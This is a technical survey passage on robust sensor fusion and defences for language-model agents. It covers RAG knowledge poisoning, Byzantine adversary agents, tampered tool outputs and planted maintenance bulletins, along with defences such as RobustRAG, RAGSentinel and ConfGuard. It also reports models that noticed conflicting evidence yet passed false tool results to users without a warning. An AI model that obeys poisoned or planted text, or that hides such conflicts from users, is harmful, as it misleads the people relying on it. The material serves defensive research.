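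The radar had little influence on the networks' output, so corrupting it did little harm, but accurate radar data could not compensate for a blurred image either. Unlike a median of three distances, which tolerates an error in any one of them, these networks tolerate corruption only in the sensor they depend on least. All five networks use both sensors, so the experiment does not show how much worse a camera-only network would have done.

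The perturbations also corrupted the data in general ways and were not designed to mislead a particular network. An attacker who moved only one car's radar points might do more harm than one who added random points everywhere.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a possible defence, which they have not tested. It divides the difference between the camera's and the radar's depth estimates by the sum of their uncertainties, and treats a large result as a warning. Comparing two sources cannot show which one is corrupted, so they propose an optional third estimate, predicted from earlier frames. That prediction would need to be reliable, and stealthy drift can corrupt it.

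### An interval from 99 past errors

Conformal prediction supplies a tolerance for a network by measuring its past errors. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, use it for a car that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead from camera images. The basic version has four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Run it on n further images for which the true distance is known, and record the size of each error.
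3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new image, report the network's estimate plus or minus q.

With 99 errors and a miss rate of 10%, the interval's half-width is the 90th smallest error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 2.4 metres and the network estimates 31 metres for a new image, the interval runs from 28.6 to 33.4 metres.

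The new image's unknown error and the 99 old ones make a list of 100 errors. If the new image is no different in kind from the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the list is sorted. It has a 90% probability of falling in one of the first 90 places, and the interval then contains the true distance. The proof does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, or any knowledge of how the network works.

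The number of recorded errors limits how high the confidence can go. With 99 errors, the largest one gives a 99% interval, and any higher confidence level requires an infinite interval. A finite 99.9% interval requires 999 errors, and the one-in-a-billion standard from the Airbus safety assessment would require about a billion.

The 90% is also an average over all images. If eight of every nine images come from daytime driving, the intervals could be right 95% of the time by day and only 50% at night. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky reduce this problem by using several networks and dividing each error by a measure of their uncertainty, which includes how much they disagree. The interval then widens when the networks disagree.

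The guarantee weakens when a controller uses several intervals. To find how fast the gap to the next vehicle is changing, the car compares two successive distances, and each interval must contain the true distance at that moment. Each can miss 10% of the time, so the guarantee that both are right falls to 80%.

### Four conformal intervals and one fault

Marzullo's algorithm can fuse conformal intervals, but an interval that misses the truth counts as a fault even if nothing has broken. Suppose four networks each produce a 90% interval for the same distance, and the designer sets f = 1. If the misses are independent, the probability that at most one interval is wrong is

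0.9⁴ + 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.656 + 0.292 = 0.948.

The proof therefore guarantees a sound output in about 94.8% of cases, which is better than any single network achieves.

If an attacker controls one of the four sources, its interval counts as the one fault the system can tolerate, so the other three must all be right. The probability of that is 0.9³, or 72.9%, which is lower than the 90% for a single honest network. At ten images a second, an average of 2.7 images each second would have no guarantee, compared with about one every two seconds when no source is hostile.

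Both figures assume independent misses, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. If all four honest networks always failed on the same images, the output would be sound 90% of the time. In the worst case, misses come in pairs on 20% of images, and the guarantee holds for only the other 80%. With one hostile source, the worst case is 70%.

The designer can compensate with wider intervals. If each of three uncorrupted intervals contains the true value 97% of the time, all three contain it at least 91% of the time, even if no two ever miss together. With 99 past errors, that means using the 97th smallest error instead of the 90th. If the errors follow a bell curve, each interval becomes about a third wider.

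### When new images differ from old ones

The counting proof requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky could ensure this by collecting all their images from a simulator with fixed settings, but conditions on a real road can't be fixed in this way.

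An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker chooses the new image. Suppose a pattern on the back of a lorry adds 20 metres to the network's distance estimate. The program still reports a tolerance of 2.4 metres, which it calculated from earlier errors, so its interval misses the true distance whenever the lorry is ahead. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky report that in experiments their intervals remained reliable under attacks on individual pixels and in unfamiliar scenes, but their theorem does not cover those attacks.

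Conditions can also change without an attacker. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the system's own behaviour changes the mix of cases. If a new steering program takes an aircraft closer to the edge of the runway, the camera network receives views that were rare in the calibration data, though its error rate for each view stays the same. In the second, the error rates themselves change, as they might in fog.

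The first kind is easier to correct. If the designer knows how much more common each type of view has become, they can give the corresponding past errors more weight and recover the original coverage.

For drifting data, Scarbro and Mangal cite adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. The method adjusts its working miss rate after every prediction. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a success raises it by 0.001. The working rate cannot go far below zero or far above one, because below zero the interval is infinite and cannot miss, and above one it is empty and always misses. Over a long run, the increases and decreases must therefore balance, which happens at about one miss for every nine successes. This holds for any sequence of cases, including one an attacker chooses.

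However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so an attacker can save the permitted misses for the moment the car has to brake. An attacker can also make the intervals useless, since with 99 stored errors, eleven misses in a row make the next interval infinite. The program also needs the true answer after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but a car estimating a distance usually has only another sensor to check against, which may be corrupted.

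Aytin, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Conjugate Aggregation*, try to calibrate networks of low-cost air-quality sensors without any true values. Their model learns each sensor's bias relative to a reference sensor that they treat as unbiased, and it sets the interval widths using values simulated from the model. The coverage guarantee therefore covers the model's predictions, not the actual air quality, so the intervals will not reveal a bias in the reference sensor.

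### Certificates against a limited attacker

Some defences come with a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter a network's answer. One method classifies many small random samples of an image's pixels and takes a majority vote. Suppose each sample contains 100 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and 80% of the samples are classified as "car". If an attacker changes some pixels, only the votes from samples that include a changed pixel can change. As long as these make up less than 30% of all samples, "car" keeps more than half the votes. The answer therefore stays the same even if an attacker changes about 175 pixels, or 0.35% of the image, to any values.

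MMCert (2024) extends this approach to models with more than one kind of input, such as a colour image and a depth image, by sampling each input separately. With 100 pixels sampled from each image and the same 80% vote, the attacker's limit of 175 changed pixels would apply to the two images combined. Because the vote shares are estimated from a finite number of samples, such a certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

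The limit is small compared with the attacks described above. A blur changes almost every pixel. If the image spans 14 metres at a distance of ten metres, a person standing there covers about 270 pixels, so even one inserted pedestrian exceeds the limit. Smaller samples would tolerate more changes, but they would give the classifier less information and make the vote less decisive. The certificate also guarantees only that the changes won't alter the majority vote, so a vote that was wrong on the original image will stay wrong.

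### Planning with uncertain error rates

A controller can also plan for a network's mistakes without bounding each one. Scarbro and Mangal do this with a shield, a program that blocks any action likely to be unsafe. The shield is given a model of how the system moves but not the system's exact state, so it relies on a network that estimates which of a few states the system is in.

The designer first runs the network on labelled images, counts how often it gives each report in each true state, and uses these counts to estimate an interval for each rate. For example, if the network is right on 180 of 200 images of one state, a 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 85% to 94%.

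As the system runs, the shield keeps a range of probabilities for each state and updates it with every report. In Scarbro and Mangal's example there are two states, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives a report that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new probability of state 1 is lowest if every uncertain number takes its least favourable value:

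(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

The most favourable values give 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield uses the lower figure. It allows the action if the designer requires a probability of at least 0.5, and blocks it if the minimum is 0.6.

Let β be the required probability, and suppose that an allowed action in a known state is always safe, as in the tests below. By the theorem, the system then stays safe for H steps with probability at least β^H, provided that the true error rates lie within their intervals. The designer can make this condition more likely to hold by widening the intervals. The table compares this guarantee with 200 simulated runs for an aircraft that follows a runway's centre line by camera, and for a robot that avoids obstacles on a grid.

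| Task | Steps | β | Guaranteed safe | Runs without a failure | Runs in which the shield blocked every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 20 | 0.90 | 12% | 74.5% | 21.5% |
| Aircraft | 20 | 0.95 | 36% | 66% | 26.5% |
| Robot | 25 | 0.90 | 7% | 88% | 71% |
| Robot | 25 | 0.95 | 28% | 94% | 81% |

The guarantee holds, but it is far below the measured safety because it multiplies the worst-case probability over every step. Much of the measured safety also comes from the robot stopping. It rarely hit an obstacle, but in most runs it reached a point where the shield allowed no action. A robot on a grid can wait when this happens, but an aircraft on a runway may not be able to.

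Accounting for uncertainty in the rates did help. When Scarbro and Mangal tuned each shield for the fewest failures, the aircraft failed in 25.5% of runs with the interval method and 35.5% with a shield that used single estimated rates. In a separate test, a shield based on conformal prediction failed in only 12.5% of runs but blocked every action in another 85.5%. The interval method failed in 32% and blocked every action in 46%.

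The certificate covers any error rates within the intervals, even if they change at every step. If an attacker lowers the network's success rate from 90% to 50%, the error rate falls outside the intervals, and the calculation continues without detecting the change. The full method is also slow. It ran on the aircraft and robot models, with 16 and 50 states, but was impractical for models with 82 and 344. A model of a street with several moving vehicles would need far more states.

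## Documents and other agents as sources

A neural network that estimates distance returns a number, which a program can compare with other numbers. Web pages and replies from other language models are prose, so the designer has to decide what counts as a reading before the agent can take a vote or a median.

A document's reading can be the answer a language model gives after seeing only that document. If the question is which mountain is highest, a page about the Himalayas leads to "Mount Everest" and a page about hiking boots leads to "I don't know". The nearest equivalent of an interval is the set of answers that do not contradict the document. The page about boots contradicts no answer, so it is like an interval from minus infinity to infinity. No manufacturer specifies how wide an uncorrupted document's interval should be, so the error bound has no numerical value. The fault bound f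 becomes a limit on how many of the documents the model reads are corrupted.

### One poisoned page in ten

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to give a language model outside information. A search program finds the k documents in a collection that best match the question, often about ten, and places them in the model's prompt. In knowledge poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the collection that rank highly for a chosen question and state a false answer, without needing access to the model. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) placed one poisoned document among ten and tested three small open models without any defence. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 24% and 65% of the questions, depending on the model, attack and question set.

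One bad document can do this much harm because all ten are in the same prompt, and the model may interpret the other nine in light of the bad one. There are no separate reports to count, as in the networks that fuse camera and radar features.

### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, restored the separate reports with a method called RobustRAG, which isolates the documents and then aggregates the answers:

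1. Divide the k retrieved passages into groups, in the simplest case one passage per group.
2. Ask the model the question once for each group, showing it only that group and allowing it to answer "I don't know".
3. Combine the answers by a rule that limits how much each one can contribute.

A corrupted passage can now change only its own group's answer. If the question has a few fixed answers, the system can choose among them by majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker can insert two, which push out the two lowest-ranked honest ones and leave eight. If five of the honest passages lead to "Everest", two to "K2" and one to "I don't know", the attacker's best move is to add two votes for K2, and Everest still wins by five to four. In general, the result is certain if the honest votes for the winner exceed those for the runner-up by more than f.

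Passages that do not answer the question add nothing to this margin. If only two of the ten retrieved passages are useful, the system can tolerate one corrupted passage but not two, even though the other eight are honest. The 2f + 1 threshold therefore applies to the useful passages, and their number varies by question.

Most answers are free text, so a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. RobustRAG therefore extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts how many answers contain each one, discards those below a threshold, and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords alone. An answer that repeats "Fuji" fifty times adds only one to that keyword's count.

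Suppose the threshold is two and the attacker controls one passage. A keyword that appears in two honest answers always survives. A keyword that appears in no honest answer, such as "Fuji", can reach a count of at most one, so it never survives. The attacker can therefore affect only whether keywords that appear in exactly one honest answer survive. To certify the result, a program runs the model on every combination of these borderline keywords and records the worst answer. Ten borderline keywords require 1,024 runs, and if there are more than 15, the program stops and reports no guarantee.

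For longer texts, a second version chooses one word at a time. The model reads each passage separately and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system adds up each word's probabilities across the passages. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one corrupted passage can change a word's total by at most 1. If the word with the highest total is not far enough ahead, the system uses the word that the model would choose without any documents.

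On one set of questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could certify that no attacker within the assumed limit could cause a wrong answer, even with full knowledge of the system. Most of their tests assume one corrupted passage among ten. The certifying program needs the honest passages and the correct answer as inputs, so researchers can use it to evaluate a system on test questions, but users cannot use it to check whether a new answer is safe.

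Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG relies on each document answering the question by itself and on the search program finding many such documents, and that it needs a separate run of the model for each. Results from Quan and colleagues support the first objection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one document, RobustRAG lowered the accuracy of all three models when there was no attack, for example from 73% to 57% for Mistral-7B. On MS-MARCO, another question set, the same model's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%. Larger groups of passages would let the model combine facts, but ten passages in pairs give only five votes, and a single group of ten is ordinary RAG.

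Pathmanathan and colleagues instead try to keep poisoned documents from reaching the model. One of their two methods hides short stretches of a document, one at a time, and measures how well the rest matches the question. If hiding a few words makes the match much worse, those words may be there only to attract the search program, so the method removes them and ranks the document again. This can lower the number of corrupted documents that a later vote must tolerate, but it does not guarantee a limit on that number.

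### Contradictions and clusters

Later work replaces keyword counts with other tests of agreement. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also obtains one answer per document. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, then compares every pair of answers, and the program keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents, so in the paper's example it keeps documents 1, 2 and 3 rather than 1, 2 and 5. The main model then reads the kept documents together, which allows it to combine facts from them.

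If the contradiction detector never errs, this recovers exactly the honest documents whenever they are a majority. If the detector is imperfect, the theorem requires that at most a fifth of the documents be corrupted and that the detector's error rates stay below certain limits. With 20 documents, four of them corrupted, the detector can wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers in at most about 3% of cases. The detector used in the paper mislabels about 9% of ordinary test pairs and 30% of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures include other mistakes as well as false contradictions, but they suggest that the condition is hard to meet. The permitted rate also falls as the number of documents grows, but the theorem guarantees a high probability of success only when that number is large.

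The two teams disagree about whether to use search rank. One team favours it because search engines have spent decades fighting manipulation, so an attacker should find it harder to corrupt the top result than the tenth. Xiang and colleagues do not rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it too, and their certificate holds wherever the corrupted passages appear. Both positions are reasonable, but the argument for trusting rank is weaker for a company's internal wiki, which lacks the defences of a large search engine.

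*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of documents. An encoder turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method forms every possible group of, say, three documents and finds the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of all the groups. It passes a weighted average of that group's embeddings to the model.

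The certificate requires that more than half of the groups contain no poisoned text. Eight texts form 56 groups of three, of which 35 are clean if one text is poisoned but only 20 if two are. The method therefore tolerates one poisoned text out of eight, whereas a simple majority of texts would tolerate three. The certificate limits only how far the embedding can move. In one typical test the limit averaged about 70 degrees, and no theorem connects such an angle to whether the answer stays correct.

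Tan and colleagues write that their method does not need poisoned texts to be separate from clean ones, but they later assume such a separation when they argue that the chosen centre is clean. In tests on MS-MARCO with Mistral-7B, the method cut the attacker's success rate from 18% to 1% and raised accuracy under attack from 33% to 63%.

### How RAGSentinel finds the odd document out

RAGSentinel, which Quan and colleagues published in August 2026, looks for agreement in the internal state of a separate model. This second model, the encoder, reads the question and the documents but does not write the answer. The defence has five steps:

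1. Record the encoder's internal state, a long list of numbers, after it reads the question alone, and again after it reads the question with each document. The difference is the shift that the document causes.
2. Keep only the numbers that respond strongly to at least one document, and shorten any shift that is unusually large.
3. Subtract the average of all the shifts. This removes what the documents have in common, which is mostly the topic.
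4. Find the geometric median of the results, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Score each document by how far its direction differs from that of the median and from those of its nearest neighbours.
5. Discard documents whose scores exceed a cutoff calculated from the scores themselves. Give the model the best half of the original number, which is five out of ten.

In one example, the question was which part of the brain contains the centres that control the heart and blood vessels. Two poisoned documents gave the cerebellum as the answer. Their scores were about 2.6 times the cutoff, so the program removed both, and the model gave the correct answer, the medulla oblongata.

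The theorem states that the five chosen documents are all honest if three assumptions hold, with certain numerical margins:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The honest documents cause similar shifts.
- Every poisoned document's shift differs from every honest one's by at least a minimum angle.

The geometric median is robust for the same reason as the ordinary median. If f of k documents are poisoned, its distance from the centre of the honest documents is at most k/(k − 2f) times the largest distance between any two honest documents. This bound becomes loose well before the attacker has a majority. The table compares the bound with the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over three sets of questions.

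| Poisoned documents out of ten | Limit on the median's displacement, in multiples of the largest honest gap | Correct answers | Attacker's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 68% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 61% | 12% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 53% | 22% |
| 4 | 5 | 44% | 36% |

With four poisoned documents, most of the documents are still unpoisoned, but more than a third of the attacks succeed. An unpoisoned majority alone therefore guarantees little.

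### Testing the three assumptions

An attacker can break the first assumption by writing most of the ten documents that the search program returns for one question. That is hard for a question about the highest mountain, because thousands of honest pages compete for the ten places. But there may be only three honest pages about a small company or a rare surname, so seven false ones would form the majority. The geometric median would then fall among the false pages, and the program would discard the true ones as outliers. Xiang and colleagues note that even a human reader could not find the right answer from such documents alone. Honest pages that copy one mistaken source can also form a false majority, as two frozen vanes did on the Airbus aircraft.

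The second assumption is stricter than it looks. After step 3 the results add up to zero, so if nine documents are honest and one is poisoned, the centre of the honest ones lies on the opposite side of zero from the poisoned one, at a ninth of its distance. The theorem requires this centre to be further from zero than 1.25 times the largest gap between two honest documents, so that gap can be at most about an eleventh of the poisoned document's distance from zero.

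Search results are rarely so uniform. In another of the paper's examples, the question is at what age Americans can withdraw money from a retirement account. Two honest pages, which listed questions without answers, scored further from the consensus than one of the two poisoned pages. The theorem's assumptions imply that every poisoned page scores worse than every honest one, so they did not hold here. The defence still worked, because the five best-scoring documents all gave the right age. The experiments are therefore better evidence for RAGSentinel than the theorem is.

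Whether the third assumption holds depends on how well the attacker writes. Quan and colleagues argue in their introduction that a false claim leaves a trace in the encoder that no rewording can erase, but in their remark on the theorem they concede that some false documents may not be distinguishable. The poisoned pages in the retirement example are clumsy. One describes 45 as an "unusually early age", and the other mentions the correct threshold of 59½. A better forgery would copy an honest page and change 59½ to 69½, and would probably shift the encoder's state almost exactly as the original does.

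Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. For each question, an attacker generated 50 poisoned documents, simulated the defence, and submitted the document most likely to pass. The highest success rate was 11%. This is encouraging, but the attacker only chose among these documents and did not write one to imitate an honest page. The researchers list an attacker who can query the encoder directly as an open problem.

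Subtle errors need separate tests. *RAGStress* (2026) includes numeric typos among its four kinds of corruption, alongside false facts, contradictions and misleadingly relevant passages. The number of corrupted documents is a poor measure of an attack's strength. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) compared three rules for corrupting passages and found that they introduced very different amounts of corruption at the same nominal level.

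Even a perfect measure of agreement could not distinguish a false document from one that reports a recent change. If a government changed the retirement age yesterday, nine old pages would agree and the one correct page would be the outlier. A designer might let recent documents override older ones, but an attack called CorruptRAG, which Tan and colleagues include in their tests, exploits that rule. Its documents describe the correct answer as outdated and supply an invented newer one. The Kalman filter had the same problem, because a reset after repeated rejections could admit either correct readings or those of a stuck sensor.

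### Agents that score their neighbours

Another language model can also be a source, and unlike a document, it can revise its answer after hearing from others. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for this called Self-Anchored Consensus, which adapts approximate agreement's method of discarding extreme values.

Each agent first answers the question and rates its own answer from 0 to 1. In every round it then does the following:

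1. It sends its answer to its neighbours in the network and receives theirs.
2. It rates each neighbour's answer itself.
3. Among the neighbours that it rated below its own answer, it drops up to F with the lowest ratings.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their ratings, and keeps or revises its own.

Suppose F is 3 and an agent rates its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It drops the three lowest-rated answers. If it had rated its own answer 0.4, it would drop only the two lowest.

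F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours any agent is assumed to have. The network must stay connected after every agent drops F messages. If seven agents all hear one another, F can be at most 3, which is fewer than half.

Lee and colleagues compared this with CP-WBFT, an earlier method in which each agent reports its own confidence and the others favour the most confident answers. Most tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, which sent a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The competition test HMMT-25 used four strong agents and three adversaries. The table shows results for networks in which every agent receives messages from every other.

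| Problems | Strong agents before any exchange | Majority vote after six rounds, CP-WBFT | Majority vote after six rounds, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the MATH test set | 81% | 43% | 80% |
| 30 commonsense questions | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 68% | 47% | 74% |
| AIME 2025 | 74% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

CP-WBFT failed because it let each source set its own weight. The adversary always claimed certainty, and the honest agents abandoned correct answers to follow it. Self-Anchored Consensus avoids this because neighbours' claims about their own reliability have no effect.

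The procedure helps mostly by preventing harm. On HMMT-25, four of the seven agents were strong and answered every problem correctly before any exchange, so a simple majority vote at the start would have scored 100%, compared with 93% after six rounds of discussion. With seven agents and six rounds, the procedure also takes 91 model calls per question. It helps most when the designer does not know which agents are strong. On the first set of MATH problems, the average agent was right 54% of the time at the start, and the majority vote at the end was right 80% of the time.

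### A guarantee about scores

Every answer that a reliable agent keeps provably has a rating at least as high as the lowest rating the agent gave to any reliable agent's answer, including its own. If the agent keeps an answer that it rated below its own, it must have dropped F others with ratings no higher. At most F of its neighbours are unreliable, so at least one of these F + 1 answers came from a reliable neighbour, and the kept answer is rated at least as high as that one. An answer rated above the agent's own also satisfies the property, because the agent itself is reliable.

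The ratings are the receiver's opinions, so an agent that rates a true answer 0.3 and a false one 0.9 keeps the false one, and the property still holds. Lee and colleagues interpret the property as ensuring that kept answers are comparable in quality to those of reliable agents, but that follows only if the ratings reflect correctness. The proof also does not cover a weak agent that rates its own answer lowest, because such an agent drops no answers.

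Lee and colleagues describe a failure much like the lock-out of an overconfident Kalman filter. An agent that is too sure of a wrong answer rates correct neighbours below itself, drops them, and stays wrong. The results on the first set of MATH problems fit this description. With every agent connected, each weak agent had four strong neighbours that were right about 80% of the time, yet the weak agents' accuracy rose only from 26% to 34%. Weak agents may also be unable to recognise a good solution.

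The experiments included only one kind of adversary, which replayed a weak model's answers. They did not include one that wrote a persuasive wrong argument or hid instructions for the receiving model in its answer. Either would target the ratings, which the whole defence depends on.

### Do Byzantine protocols suit language models?

Classical Byzantine protocols were designed for computers that run the same program on the same input. Their outputs should be identical, so any difference proves a fault. Two honest language models may word the same answer differently or reach different conclusions, and so may one model on two attempts, so a difference between their outputs is much weaker evidence of a fault.

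Corruption can also develop over time. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, observe that traditional protocols assume static nodes, while agents that learn and change roles need a different fault model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. The agent would pass reliability tests in the meantime.

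Corruption can also spread through the protocol. In the generals' problem, a loyal general who receives false messages from a traitor still follows the procedure correctly, but a language model that reads a false argument may adopt it and repeat it to others. This happened with CP-WBFT on AIME 2025, where the strong agents' accuracy fell from 78% to zero. A bound on the number of initial adversaries did not limit how many agents ended up wrong.

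The reply is that a Byzantine fault can involve any behaviour, so it already includes mistakes, manipulation and slow corruption. Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round, whether through error or malice, because other agents cannot tell the difference. An agent that makes an honest mistake is therefore Byzantine only temporarily. Keyword counts and ratings can be used to compare answers that are worded differently. Ordinary software can relay the messages between agents, so the classical protocols can still ensure that every agent receives the same set of answers.

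This reply makes the definition fit, but it makes f hard to bound. If every wrong answer counts as a fault, f varies from question to question, and no manufacturer's failure rate limits it. Suppose seven agents each err on 30% of questions, independently of one another. More than three are then wrong on about 13% of questions, which a guarantee for three faults does not cover. If one of the seven is an adversary that always answers wrongly, the figure is about 26%. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures may well be higher. The guarantee fails often enough that the system needs another check as well.

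Agents with different jobs may not be estimating the same quantity either. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had six language-model reviewers, with specialities such as security and cost, judge the same technical proposals. Two such reviewers can disagree while both are right, so the majority view is not necessarily more accurate. Averaging their scores lets high scores from other reviewers outweigh a serious security objection. Giving each reviewer a veto protects that objection, but it also lets a single corrupted reviewer block every proposal.

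## Agents that test observations against a model

An agent that runs a calculation or sends a question to a search tool gets a single result, so it cannot take a vote. It can only compare the result with what it already has reason to believe, which may come from the language model's own knowledge, a physical law, or a record of earlier observations. This comparison is the agent's counterpart of the innovation gate.

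### Language models without a separate gate

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models make this comparison unaided. They gave 14 models a web search, an assistant model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code, and altered only the part of each result that affected the answer. In one search test, the altered pages named Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one. The models carried such plausible errors into their final answers in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for calculations.

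People use search tools to learn things they don't know, so accepting a result is often reasonable. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the questions that each model could answer correctly without the tool. Even there, the false result replaced the correct answer 56% of the time for search, 27% for summaries and 34% for calculations. Four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, lost between 33% and 40% of their correct answers in a smaller search test. The models rejected most absurd results. When the altered pages contained a value such as "11" for the chancellor's name, it appeared in only 13% of answers.

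Many models detected the conflict and still reported the false result. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in at least 88% of the code runs where they adopted the false number, and the correct number in at least 64%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results included a warning to the user.

Instructions helped a little. Yang and colleagues told six models to compare each result with their own knowledge, which lowered the adoption of false search results from 75% to 68%. But this instruction lowered accuracy with correct results from 94% to 91%, because the models rejected more true results. Telling them to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption to 70% without reducing accuracy.

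### A gate based on wear

A designer can also put the test in a separate program. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this for an agent that maintains industrial machines. A neural network reads the last 30 cycles of sensor data and estimates how many operating cycles the machine has left. A language model reads the estimate, looks up procedures in manuals and issues work orders. An attacker may alter the sensor data slightly to change the estimate, or plant text in the manuals to change what the language model does.

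The simplest check the program could make is to reject any estimate outside 0 to 125 cycles, since remaining life cannot be negative and the network never estimates more than 125. But an attacker can raise a failing engine's estimate from 10 cycles to 70 without leaving this range, and the agent will then postpone a repair that the engine needs now.

Physics gives a stronger test. Without repairs, remaining life never rises, and below the cap of 125 it falls by one cycle per cycle of use. ConfGuard uses this to predict each new estimate from earlier ones:

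1. Take the last k estimates that the monitor admitted for this machine.
2. Subtract from each the number of cycles since it was made. When setting the upper limit, leave estimates near the cap unchanged, because a healthy machine can stay there for a long time.
3. Take the median of the results, which Arunkumar and colleagues call the anchor.
4. Reject the new estimate if it is above or below the anchor by more than a set tolerance, or if the lower end of its conformal interval is too far below zero.

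Suppose the last five admitted estimates were 80, 79, 81, 77 and 76, made five, four, three, two and one cycles ago. Subtracting one for each cycle since then gives 75, 75, 78, 75 and 75, so the anchor is 75. With a tolerance of 20, the monitor admits estimates from 55 to 95. If it rejects an estimate, that estimate never enters the history, and a human planner takes over the decision.

A second check covers the language model's decision. A fixed rule orders immediate maintenance if the whole conformal interval is below 25 cycles, no action if the whole interval is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. The program rejects any work order whose urgency differs from the rule's, and gives the model one more try before calling a human. In one example, the interval runs from 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, and a planted bulletin leads the model to order immediate maintenance. The order accurately reports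 the estimate of 70 cycles, so a check on the number alone would pass it. The second check rejects the order because the rule calls for an inspection.

### Setting the tolerance from whole engine lives

The usual conformal method scores many past windows separately and chooses a tolerance that 95% of them meet. It fails here because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, and because each rejection changes the history against which the monitor judges later windows. With k = 5 and a target of 5%, this method rejected 14% of uncorrupted windows overall, and about a third or more of the windows for a tenth of the engines.

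Arunkumar and colleagues therefore treat an engine's whole record as one case. They run the complete monitor on m uncorrupted records, multiply the tolerance by a trial factor, and note the share of windows L that the monitor rejects in each record. If a larger factor happens to give a higher share, they use the higher one. They then choose the smallest factor for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ ρ,

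where ρ is the acceptable share of false rejections. The extra 1 stands for the next engine, as if the monitor rejected every one of its windows. With 50 records and ρ = 5%, the observed shares may average at most 3.1%. With 19 records they must all be zero, and with fewer no finite tolerance qualifies, so the monitor never rejects anything. A target of 1% needs at least 99 records.

After this correction, the monitor with k = 5 rejected 3.4% of uncorrupted windows. The guarantee holds on average over engines similar to those in the calibration set, so the monitor may still reject a much larger share of uncorrupted windows from an unusual engine.

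### Results with and without the monitor

The main tests used 10,196 windows from 100 simulated jet engines. In the first test, an attacker who knew the tolerance could corrupt one window, as long as the monitor did not reject it. With only a fixed range, the attacker could trigger needless maintenance in 52.9% of the windows from healthy engines and hide the danger in 15.1% of those from failing engines. With the anchor and k = 30, these figures fell to 4.6% and 0%, while the monitor rejected 2.7% of uncorrupted windows.

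Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for statistically unusual sensor data. It stopped a fixed attack completely, but an attacker who adapted to its threshold succeeded in 50.4% of healthy windows. Unlike the anchor, the detector does not limit how far the estimate can move. The anchor worked less well on data from a compressor on the Porto metro, where an attacker could still hide 18.3% of dangerous windows.

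The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the full agent ran with an open language model, Qwen3-14B. The sensor attack is fixed and makes healthy engines look worn. The last two rows include a monitor that tracks which parts of a work order came from retrieved text.

| Protection | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field | Altered sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
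| Rule stated in the prompt | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Anchor check only | 26% | 16% | 8% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 18% | 88% |
| Both checks | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| Origin tracking only | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| Both checks and origin tracking | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The zeros in the first column show only that the software worked as intended. An attack on urgency counts as successful if the order differs from the rule, and the program rejects every such order.

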